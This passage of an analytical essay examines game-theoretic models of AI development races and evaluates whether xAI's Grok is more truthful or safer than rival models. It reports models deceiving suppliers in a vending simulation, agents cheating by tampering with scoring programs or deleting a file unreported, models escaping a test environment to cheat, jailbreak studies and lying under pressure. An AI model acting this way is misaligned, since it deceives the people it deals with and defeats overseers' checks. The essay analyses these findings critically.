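Rivals may not slow down at all if one lab shows only slight restraint. In Gan's model, they slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses, where N is the number of labs. With three labs that multiple is 3, which is the ratio Gan assumes, so slight restraint makes rivals neither slow down nor speed up. With four labs the multiple is 8, and rivals with spare computing power speed up if the prize is worth less than that.

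Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about setting an example. In their model, if one company can convincingly commit to a slower, safer course, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off, according to UChicago Harris. In the same model, a government project that put safety ahead of speed could make private companies more cautious. This is the closest any race model comes to supporting the entry of a careful competitor, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that such measures help "in some environments".

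This result depends on rivals believing the commitment. A government can fund a project that will never make a profit, but a company that promises to go slowly can make money by breaking its promise, and its rivals know this. Musk's reported remark that his company had to build such an AI before others did would not reassure them.

It also matters which company holds back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, so a second-place firm can stop completely without reducing the immediate danger. In one equilibrium, the leader pauses until its rival catches up, and the two then wait together for safety knowledge to advance. The leader can risk this because its rival also wants to avoid a disaster. If Musk is right that Anthropic leads, Anthropic's restraint would therefore matter more than xAI's.

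A developer's connections may matter as much as its position. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) simulated developers in a network through which successful strategies spread. When a small minority, the best-connected developers, committed to safety whatever happened, safety rose sharply across the network. Converting moderately connected developers then added less. This is one way premise 4 could hold, but only for a developer whose practices others copy. Finding out whether AI companies copy one another's safety practices requires looking at their record.

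### If every lab published its discoveries

Gan found one arrangement in which labs move as slowly as they would under a common rule, even though no one sets a limit. Each lab immediately publishes whatever it learns about making models more powerful, so all the labs build on the same knowledge and reach each stage together.

This removes both causes of the race in Gan's model. Nobody can get ahead, so working faster doesn't improve any lab's chance of the prize. The hazard externality also ends. A lab that does a third of the research now accounts for a third of the time saved and a third of the added danger, so it faces the same trade-off between the two as the industry as a whole. Each lab therefore accepts another month of delay whenever all of them together would. The average share of computing power used for capability research falls to 0.06 percent, as it does under the common rule.

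If truth-seeking means candor, this is an impressive result for it, but it requires the extreme candor of making discoveries public. A company that admitted its accidents and published its safety tests but kept its training methods secret would not change the contest for the prize. Neither would an accurate chatbot. A rule that let outsiders monitor how much computing power goes to safety would also be a different policy, because it would not make any discovery public.

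In practice, publication would also fall short of Gan's ideal. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start until it does. In the model, every month of head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8 percent, so a six-month delay would improve them by 57 percent. If labs keep their best research secret, they have a reason to speed up that research. Foreign labs, which Gan leaves out of the model, would also see anything a lab publishes for its domestic rivals. If they published nothing in return, they could use the shared discoveries to pull ahead.

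A single candid lab would have the same problem with its domestic rivals. Gan's result requires *every* lab to publish. If only one did, its rivals could use its discoveries to go faster while keeping their own secret. Alexander made this objection to OpenAI in 2015 with his example of Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Alexander and Gan reach opposite conclusions about openness because Gan assumes that labs with the same knowledge finish at the same time and with the same precautions, whereas Dr. Amoral gets ahead by skipping the precautions.

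### The Saviour's Trap

Musk's case for entering the race rests on his belief that his AI would be safer than others'. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows how such a belief can make a race more dangerous. In its model, two developers decide when to deploy a very powerful AI. The first to deploy takes the whole prize if the AI is safe, and both suffer if it isn't.

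Suppose deployment costs 10 and a developer thinks its own AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe. The table shows how valuable the AI would have to be for the developer to deploy it.

| Developer's situation | If a catastrophe costs each developer 50 | If it costs each developer 100 |
|---|---|---|
| It has no rival | 16.7 | 22.2 |
| It thinks its rival's AI is equally safe | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| It gives its rival's AI only an 80 percent chance of being safe | 5.6 | 0 |

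A developer with no rival waits longer when a catastrophe would be worse. With an equally safe rival, it stops taking the catastrophe into account, because it would face the same 10 percent risk if the rival deployed first. It may then deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so, a situation that Tan calls the "suicide region". In the last row, the developer thinks that it is *protecting* the world by going first, since it would cut the risk from 20 to 10 percent. Tan calls the value of this protection the saviour premium:

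saviour premium = cost of a catastrophe × (own chance of being safe − rival's chance of being safe)

The premium is 5 if a catastrophe costs 50, and 10 if it costs 100. In the second case the premium covers the entire cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy even an AI with no commercial value. The developers that fear a catastrophe most therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan's examples are the founding of xAI and the arguments that Altman and Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, have made for their own companies.

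If two developers each think they are the safer one, at least one is wrong, but both have a reason to deploy early. In Tan's model, an AI becomes safer the longer its developer works on safety, so deploying early makes both AIs more dangerous.

The premium is sometimes real. If a reckless rival is about to deploy, the world is better off when a safer developer deploys first. But it is dangerous to assume that the only alternative to deploying now is letting the rival deploy now, as Tan's developers do. If the rival needed another year, the careful developer could spend that year on safety. Tan also assumes that the loser gets nothing, but several AI companies already earn billions of dollars at the same time. If the loser kept a quarter of the market, the threshold of 11.1 in the middle row would double to 22.2.

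A developer that was truth-seeking about *its own safety record* would sometimes conclude that it should let a competitor go first. Musk has not proposed this kind of honesty, but it could help. Suppose a developer admitted to itself that its AI had only an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's had 90 percent. The premium would become a penalty, and if a catastrophe caused a loss of 50, the developer would wait until its AI was worth 18.8.

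### When the most optimistic developer decides

Developers can also do harm without thinking they are better than others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each of them can start a project alone, and will do so if they think it would do good. The person with the most favorable estimate therefore decides for the whole group, and that estimate is likely to be too high.

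Suppose training a certain model would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each developer's estimate of the value includes a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One developer alone would wrongly go ahead 16 percent of the time. With N developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.84^N

This is about 50 percent for four developers and 58 percent for five. None of them is selfish or biased, and their average estimate becomes more accurate as the group grows, but any one developer can act on its own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of rabbits in Australia, where many people could have introduced them but it took only one. Thomas Austin released some in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm.

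If a sixth developer joined and always judged such projects correctly, the chance of harm would still be 58 percent. That developer could refuse to train the model, but it couldn't stop the others unless they listened to it. A pause that works only if everyone takes part has the same problem, because the developer least convinced by the idea can make it fail by not joining.

Tan treats the saviour premium as a formal version of this curse, but the two mistakes are different. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project is equally good or bad whoever carries it out. Musk would reject that assumption because he thinks it matters a great deal who builds the AI. A developer could easily make both mistakes by underestimating the project's danger and overestimating itself.

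Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. In one version of their model, two people should each go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. People can also learn from one another's behavior, which *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* explores. Someone who sees that equally capable people have all declined to act has evidence that he has missed something. Learning this way works poorly in an AI race, because developers conceal what they have decided not to build and a rival may go ahead only because it wants to win.

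*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disputes the view that acting alone is usually harmful, and argues that it is mostly beneficial. Disclosure is a good example. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a secret becomes more likely to get out as more journalists learn it, because only one has to publish. This can be harmful if the secret is how to build a hydrogen bomb, but it is useful if a company has hidden a dangerous test result. Exposure is a best-shot problem, so one honest developer can be enough to bring such a result to light.

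### Five ways to help

A developer could reduce the danger from its rivals by building defenses against their AI, exposing their faults, making safety measures cheaper, giving governments a reason to act, or winning the race, but good intentions alone are not enough for any of these.

Defensive tools include software that finds and repairs security flaws before attackers exploit them, and guardrails such as the one Bengio has proposed. Their value depends on what attack and defense cost. In Varian's model of a defender and an attacker, the side whose effort is cheaper relative to its stake wins. Suppose a hospital would lose 100 from a break-in, an attacker would gain 20, and a unit of effort costs each of them 1. The hospital's cost is 1 percent of its stake and the attacker's is 5 percent, so the attacker gives up. If AI then cuts the attacker's cost to 0.1, or 0.5 percent of its stake,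 the hospital has to defend as hard as it can while the attacker keeps trying. A developer that offered a tool making defense ten times cheaper as well would restore the hospital's advantage, provided that the hospital installed it. To protect against an AI that has escaped human control, the tool would also have to work against a system that may be more capable than the developer's best model, which is a serious difficulty for a developer that is behind.

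To expose a rival's faults, a developer needs evidence and an audience that can punish the rival. Competitors can test one another's released products, but they can't inspect unreleased models without permission, and the public may discount an accusation from a company that profits by making it. Tan argues that reliable monitoring reduces the pressure to rush while everyone can see that no rival is close to finishing, because the leader then has time to work on safety. But near the end, monitoring may increase the danger, because a developer that learns its rival is about to win may deploy an unsafe AI at once to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the winner's profits.

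Safety methods that take fewer resources look more promising. One lab can discover them and every lab can use them, so this is a best-shot problem, and rivals can adopt them without falling behind in the race. In Gan's model, if every lab's safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept to the same pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs respond by raising their capability research from 50 to 61 percent of computing power, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tested, this faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

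The remaining benefit is large. If safety research became 50 percent more productive, the risk in the race would be 59 percent, nearly as low as when one of the three labs almost stops. If it became twice as productive, the risk would be 44 percent. In this model, a lab could do more good by giving its rivals a much better safety method than by withdrawing from the race, and it could still compete for the prize. But it would have to discover the method, publish it and get its rivals to use it. The rivals would also have to keep up their own safety spending. Gan's model assumes they would, but the experiments on free riding give some reason to doubt it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that labs work together on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. Such collaboration could make publication and adoption easier.

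A developer could achieve much more by persuading a government to impose a common rule, because in Gan's main calibration such a rule cuts the risk to 6 percent. A candid lab can provide useful evidence by reporting what went wrong with its own models, and its practices show how much care a working company can afford. Varian finds that in weakest-link problems, making a company pay for any damage isn't enough to produce the best level of care. Courts need a standard of due care and should hold companies liable only when they fall below it. A careful developer could help a court or regulator set that standard.

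The government also has to be willing to act. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival country. Even clear evidence of danger may not be enough, since Tan's model implies that a limited disaster would leave the reward for finishing first unchanged. Some agreements also don't address speed. In September 2026, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and outside audits but is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan therefore expects it to lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

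Some careful developers may ask for rules because they would fall behind competitors if they were careful alone. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago Harris, says companies may support regulation because it relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety. Such a request can be both sincere and self-interested.

Winning outright is the only one of the five that doesn't require anyone else's cooperation, at least until the race is over. The careful developer has to finish first while staying careful, which is hard because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes, those willing to abandon safety may get there first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing weakens the safety research a safe victory would depend on. Researchers have to measure how dangerous a model is, and work out how to control it, before the next model replaces it. A developer with a long lead could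 give up some of it to do this work, but one that is trying to catch up doesn't have that option.

Finishing first would not end the danger either, if the other labs could still build their own AIs a few months later. In the example of the five developers, a safe winner that let its rivals continue would leave the risk from them in place, just as adding a safe sixth developer would. To remove that risk, the winner would have to persuade the others to stop or be powerful enough to make them. A company that could force every other AI developer in the world to stop would have the kind of power that Musk wanted to keep from Google when he helped found OpenAI.

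## Has Grok been more truthful or safer than its rivals?

A new competitor can improve an industry only if it offers something better, and xAI claims to offer a more truthful AI. Premise 5 is that it does. Outsiders have tested how often Grok gets facts wrong, whether it lies under pressure, whether it treats opposing political sides equally, and whether it cheats on tasks. Its results range from the best in the industry to nearly the worst.

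### Facts and guesses

AA-Omniscience, a test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, asks AI models hard factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software. A model may answer or admit that it doesn't know. Accuracy is the share of all questions that it gets right. The "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that it doesn't get right:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

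Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 incorrectly and declines the other 30. Its hallucination rate is 25 percent, because it gave wrong answers to 10 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. A model with a low rate usually declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer, which is a kind of honesty. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, is closer to truthfulness.

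In April 2026, Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate of any model tested by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm, at 17 percent. The lowest rate for another developer's model was 25 percent. This is the best evidence for premise 5, because xAI's model was more likely than any competitor's to decline to answer when it lacked the correct answer.

The lead didn't last. Grok 4.7, which xAI released in September, had a hallucination rate of 29 percent and an accuracy of 47 percent, according to Cross (2026), in *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success*. In October, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that most models could answer and issued a harder version. The lowest rates on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* belong to two of Google's Gemini 4 models, at 4 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 percent, and the highest net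 score (right answers minus wrong ones), at 67. These figures imply roughly the following results for every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (older, easier version) | 47 | 15 | 38 | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (newer, harder version) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |

Fable is about twice as likely to guess when it can't answer correctly, but it gives fewer wrong answers overall because it usually answers correctly. Most models score lower on the newer version, so the comparison is probably biased in Grok's favor. Which model is more truthful depends on what the user needs. Someone who can't check the answers may prefer a model that more often declines to answer instead of guessing, but a low hallucination rate is not hard to achieve by itself. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably has little factual knowledge, has the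 third-lowest rate on the newer version.

### Fact-checking on X

Users of Musk's social network X can tag Grok under a post to ask whether the post is true. *Fact-check?* (2026), which reviews research on this practice, cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and the competing AI service Perplexity between February and September 2025.

In another study it reviews, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time. With so few posts, the 1.4-point gap could easily be chance, so Grok agreed with a professional about as often as another professional did. This is a good result for a free service that answers in seconds. It does not show that Grok was usually right, because the fact-checkers disagreed with each other on about four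 posts in ten, so some of their verdicts must have been wrong.

The same study found that the people who asked Grok leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. This is an argument for having several competitors, because someone who would ignore a correction from a chatbot that seems to favor the other party may accept one from Grok. But the effect on public debate may be small. A study of 169,137 exchanges found that Grok's answers often reached only small audiences. However, the posts people asked about overlapped little with those that receive Community Notes, which are corrections written by X's users, so Grok was checking claims that might otherwise have gone unchecked.

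### Lying under pressure

The MASK benchmark separates honesty from knowledge. Testers ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then give it a reason to say something else, for example by telling it to act as the spokesman for a company with a scandal to hide. The model counts as dishonest if it contradicts its own belief, but not if it repeats a falsehood it believes.

xAI gave this kind of honesty an official role in its safety work. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company discusses tendencies that could make the model hard to control, and says that its main focus is on measuring and reducing deceptive answers. Its 2025 safety framework also set a limit, which was a dishonesty rate of 50 percent on MASK. A model could therefore lie in 49 of 100 such tests and still meet the standard. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls this threshold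 "comically bad".

xAI exceeded even this limit a week after publishing the framework, when it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. According to the post, the company did not directly acknowledge the violation. It argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 of helping with dangerous projects, and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The second argument is reasonable if the worry is that a chatbot will mislead the public. It is much weaker if the worry is losing control of an AI, because a coding agent works inside other people's computer systems, often with nobody watching each step.

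xAI deserves some credit for candor, since the critic could only catch the violation because xAI had published both the limit and the result. But a limit that gives way within a week does little to restrain anyone. The 71.9 percent figure also describes one coding model from 2025, so it is a poor guide to how honest Grok is now.

More recently, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compared how the three models ran a simulated vending machine. Each started with $500 and had one simulated year to make as much money as it could. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. All three deceived their suppliers. Opus invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed on, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments.

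Grok was no more honest than its rivals here. The three models also competed directly in four games, running machines at the same location, and did not collude. That is mildly encouraging for premise 2, because collusion is one way competition can fail, but competing for customers did not make any of the models honest with suppliers.

### Political even-handedness

Musk often presents Grok as the alternative to chatbots with a political slant. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used thousands of prompts to test whether six models gave opposing political views equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. A model that wrote a full essay for a tax cut but only three sentences against it would score badly. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed about as well as Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and better than OpenAI's GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 4. Grok's good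 result is credible because Anthropic has little reason to flatter a competitor, but Anthropic also designed the test, and its own model was among the top scorers.

In *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, Promptfoo, a company that makes AI testing tools, had four models answer political questions on a seven-point scale and score one another's answers. Its summary of the results, *Grok 4 political bias*, reports that all four models, including Grok, leaned left. Grok gave extreme answers twice as often as its competitors. It was also 14.1 percent harsher on Musk's companies than on other corporations, the opposite of what one would expect if it favored its owner. Promptfoo calls this harshness an overcorrection.

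Both results can be right, because a model that strongly supports the left on some questions and the right on others may look balanced on average. Neither test measures truthfulness. If one side of a dispute has the facts wrong, a chatbot that treats both sides equally is less accurate than one that favors the correct side. Both tests used Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and has since replaced several times.

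### Cheating on tasks

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One test measures the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

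| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Only one of the 20 models did worse than Grok. The estimates are imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, but that can't explain a gap of nearly 47 points. Age can't explain it either, because Opus 5.5 was also new when Andon Labs tested it alongside Grok 4.7 in September. Gray Swan has a potential conflict of interest because it sells private evaluations to AI developers. However, it says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts.

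This result damages premise 5 more than a poor quiz score would. An agent that fools the scoring program misrepresents its work, which is what Patel feared when he told Musk that reinforcement learning can reward an AI for cheating. According to xAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), the company trained that model with reinforcement learning for longer than its predecessor and on harder tasks. That may have made the problem worse, but the low scores of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models suggest that a developer can train capable agents without so much cheating. Google's models scored from 8 to 63 percent, so a result for one Grok model doesn't settle how the next one will behave.

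### Refusing dangerous requests

Grok has done better on some tests of whether it helps people cause harm. In September 2026 LatchBio published tests of whether AI models can tell ordinary biological research from requests that conceal a hazard. According to *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), xAI's own account of the results, Grok 4.6 was the strongest model tested at refusing the disguised dangerous tasks while still completing routine work. Doing well at both matters because a model could refuse every dangerous request by refusing everything.

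xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) also reports that the model refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, even when users try to trick it. xAI measured this with its own set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards. Each one was a single message, and a determined attacker would not stop after one.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organization FAR.AI, estimated how much a determined attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably makes a model help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything it tried, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The estimated cost of an attack varied more than a hundredfold across the four models.

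xAI may have improved its safeguards since then, because LatchBio tested a newer Grok. The two tests also measure different abilities, and a model that is good at spotting a disguised request may still give in to a persistent attacker. FAR.AI's results make safety look like a weakest-link problem, because attackers can use whichever model is cheapest to break.

### "White genocide", May 2025

Tests measure how a model usually behaves. Several incidents also show what happened when xAI changed Grok's instructions or failed to anticipate how people would use it.

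On May 14, 2025, Grok began replying to X posts about subjects such as a baseball player's salary with unrelated comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk has promoted. xAI said the next day that somebody had made an unauthorized change to the bot's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. xAI said the change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated its policies and values. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor the bot around the clock, but it did not name the person responsible.

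It was the second such episode in three months. In February, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and xAI reversed it.

Both cases bear on Grok's truthfulness, because someone at xAI told it what to say or which evidence to disregard. They also show how much control an AI company's staff have over what millions of people read. Musk's warning about forcing an AI to lie applies well to the May incident, though the pressure came from inside his own company. Publishing the prompts was a good response because it lets outsiders see some kinds of interference, but it doesn't reveal changes to a model's training, which could have the same effect.

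### Antisemitic posts and Musk's opinions, July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed an update to the software around the bot, which it said had been live for 16 hours. The update had restored old instructions telling Grok to be blunt, not to fear offending politically correct people, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, Grok copied the views of extremist users. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please".

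If this explanation is correct, Grok became more likely to offend some people because it was sycophantic towards others. This was a safety failure, and it also casts doubt on the idea that a developer can make a chatbot more truthful by removing the pressure to be polite.

Grok 4 came out the day after the posts. Users soon noticed that it sometimes searched X for what Musk had said when they asked its opinion on a controversial subject, such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The programmer Simon Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt. xAI said the model's reasoning was that, as an AI, it had no opinions, so it looked for the views of xAI or Musk to align itself with the company. xAI then changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis.

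Nobody seems to have told Grok to consult Musk, which makes the incident more interesting as evidence about owner control. A model that knows who made it may defer to its maker without being told to, and looking for hidden instructions would not reveal this. Such deference is hard to reconcile with Promptfoo's finding that the same model was harsher on Musk's companies than on others. Perhaps Grok 4 deferred to Musk only when asked for its personal opinion. A truth-seeking AI should treat its owner's opinion as one piece of evidence among many, and as fairly weak evidence on most political questions.

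### Sexualized images and lawsuits

The most serious incident involved sexualized images and had little to do with truth. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, which says Grok introduced image generation and editing for all users in December 2025. By January it was clear that people could use the tool to make realistic sexualized images of real people. Researchers warned that some of the images appeared to show children.

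Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23, 2026. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win tens of millions of users for a "lagging product", and that they marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. New Mexico sued Musk, xAI, SpaceX and related companies on December 1. The state alleges that Grok generated dozens of sexualized images of New Mexicans, including real children, without their knowledge or consent. According to the complaint, as described in Faisal's *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (2026), staff, testers and users told xAI and Musk many times that Grok tended to make such images even when nobody asked for them. Managers allegedly dismissed or ignored these warnings.

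xAI says that sexual content involving minors is abhorrent and has no place in Grok. It blames "bad actors" for misusing the tool, and says that it promptly tightened its protections and reports offenders to the police. No court has ruled on these claims. xAI's explanation and the states' allegations could both be partly true, since criminals may have misused Grok and xAI may have made it unusually easy to misuse.

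If the allegation about ignored warnings is correct, it is also evidence about candor. A company seeking the truth about its own risks would want to hear from employees who think its product endangers children, and would act on what it learned. The case also shows the limits of penalties. New Mexico is seeking $5,000 for each willful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026). If a court counted 50 images as 50 violations, the fine would be $250,000, which is trivial for SpaceX. The state's demands that the companies give up profits and change their practices could cost far more.

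### Safety reports, staff and ratings

xAI publishes model cards, which describe how a model performed on safety tests, but not always in time for customers to use them. Grok 4 came out on July 9, 2025, and its card bears the date August 20. Musk was already praising Grok 4.20's answers in February 2026, and its card is from April 7. For that model, xAI gave an early version to outside testers, with a focus on catastrophic risks.

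xAI's framework of December 30, 2025 sets out how the company handles serious risks and says that it complies with California's law on transparency in frontier AI. That law took effect two days later. xAI had published an earlier framework voluntarily, so the law is not the only reason it has one. But a legal duty makes the document weaker evidence of unusual candor, because its largest competitors have the same duty.

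The people who would carry out these policies have often left. In January 2026, as the image scandal grew, CNN reported that three xAI employees who worked on safety and model behavior had announced their departures in the preceding weeks. Most of Musk's original co-founders have also left, including Kosic, who warned at the launch about a few companies monopolizing AI and later returned to OpenAI. These departures make it harder to build a strong safety team, but they don't prove that xAI neglected safety, because people leave young companies for many reasons.

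Outside experts have not rated xAI highly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Musk once helped to fund, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. In December 2025 it gave xAI a D, compared with a C for Google DeepMind and a C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, the highest grades it gave. The grades depend on the judgment of a small panel and predate much of xAI's work in 2026, but they are not evidence that xAI leads the industry in candor about risk.

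### How much can xAI influence its rivals?

xAI is a serious competitor. In August 2026 Grok 4.6 scored 61 on a general index of AI ability, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Anthropic's best models, which scored 62 and 63, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). (SpaceXAI is another name for xAI.) Its listed prices were also more than 60 percent below those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In late November, AI agents running on Grok handled 20 percent of the online orders that AI agents placed during the Cyber Week sales, as Voss (2026), in *Grok 4.7 Handled 20% of Cyber Week AI Orders*, reports from data by the payments security company Forter.

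Grok stayed near the top only briefly. By late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on a revised version of the index, with Google next, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Musk, who had conceded in July that Anthropic led the field, said in November that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, as International Business Times UK reported. He also predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Few chief executives admit that their next product is worse than a competitor's, and Musk's candor counts in favor of premise 5. But admitting that a model is less capable may do xAI little harm, and it would be more useful to admit that a model is less safe.

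xAI's low prices and many users let it put pressure on its rivals, and that pressure is most likely to work on price, because customers notice a lower bill at once. The best evidence that xAI has made rivals more truthful is that Google's hallucination rate fell to 4 percent within months of Grok 4.20 achieving the lowest rate, 17 percent. If Google was responding to Grok, premise 2 worked as Musk hoped, but there is no evidence that it was, and Anthropic took first place overall with a model that guesses more than half the time when it doesn't know the answer.

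xAI may be adding to the competitive pressure to weaken safeguards. Virginia alleges that the company removed safeguards to promote a lagging product, which is what race models predict a trailing competitor will do. A rival that lost customers to "spicy mode" would have a reason to loosen its own rules. When xAI accuses another company of training its AI to lie, or warns a government about a competitor's model, its own record makes the claim easier to dismiss, even if it is true.

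Premise 5 could still hold for another developer, because the argument requires only one truth-seeking competitor, which doesn't have to be xAI. But each candidate has a different strength. Google's newest models guess least, yet one of its other models cheated more than Grok. OpenAI's newest model cheated least, and Anthropic's has the most accurate knowledge. However, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both deceived their suppliers when there was money to make.

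## Have AI companies made one another safer in practice?

xAI's influence on its rivals is hard to detect, but another company set out years ago to have the kind of influence that premise 2 describes. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that they wanted to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". He calls this a "race to the top". The theory concerns how a developer behaves, not whether its AI seeks the truth, so it could be right even if Musk is wrong about truth-seeking.

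### How safety frameworks spread

The best evidence for a race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks, in which developers state which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, before any of its main rivals.

| Date | What developers published | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's framework | Britain was preparing an AI safety summit for November |
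| December 2023 | OpenAI's first version | The White House had obtained voluntary safety promises in July |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's framework | Days later, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Meta's framework and a draft from xAI | The Seoul promise fell due at a summit in Paris |
| August 2025 | xAI's finished version | New European Union duties for makers of general-purpose AI took effect |
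| January 2026 | Updated versions from several developers | California began to require frameworks from large frontier developers |

OpenAI and Google followed within eight months, though no law required them to. Their frameworks had the same basic design as Anthropic's, with tests for dangerous abilities and stronger safeguards once a model reached a set level. Anthropic had hoped for this, but the idea was not its alone. The nonprofit now called METR had been promoting policies of this kind, and British officials asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the November 2023 summit. Meta and xAI waited until the Seoul promise fell due. Anthropic's example probably gave other companies something to copy, while governments gave the slower ones a deadline. The slower companies matter most if preventing a catastrophe depends mainly on the least careful developer.

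The practice of publishing test results spread too, though Anthropic did not start it. OpenAI released a "system card", its version of a model card, with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic published a similar document for Claude 2 that July. Companies have sometimes dropped the practice when it was inconvenient. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its model card only weeks later, after critics complained. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. California's law now requires a report with each new frontier model, so the system cards of 2026 are weak evidence of what competition alone would produce.

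Legal duties also make it harder to tell how much a recent series of disclosures owed to candor. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in order to cheat on an internal evaluation. By early August Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents too. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic had reported four cases by the end of September. One company's admission may make it easier for others to admit similar failures, since none of them then stands out. But California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and when a company's AI breaks into someone else's computers, the victim may reveal it even if the company doesn't.

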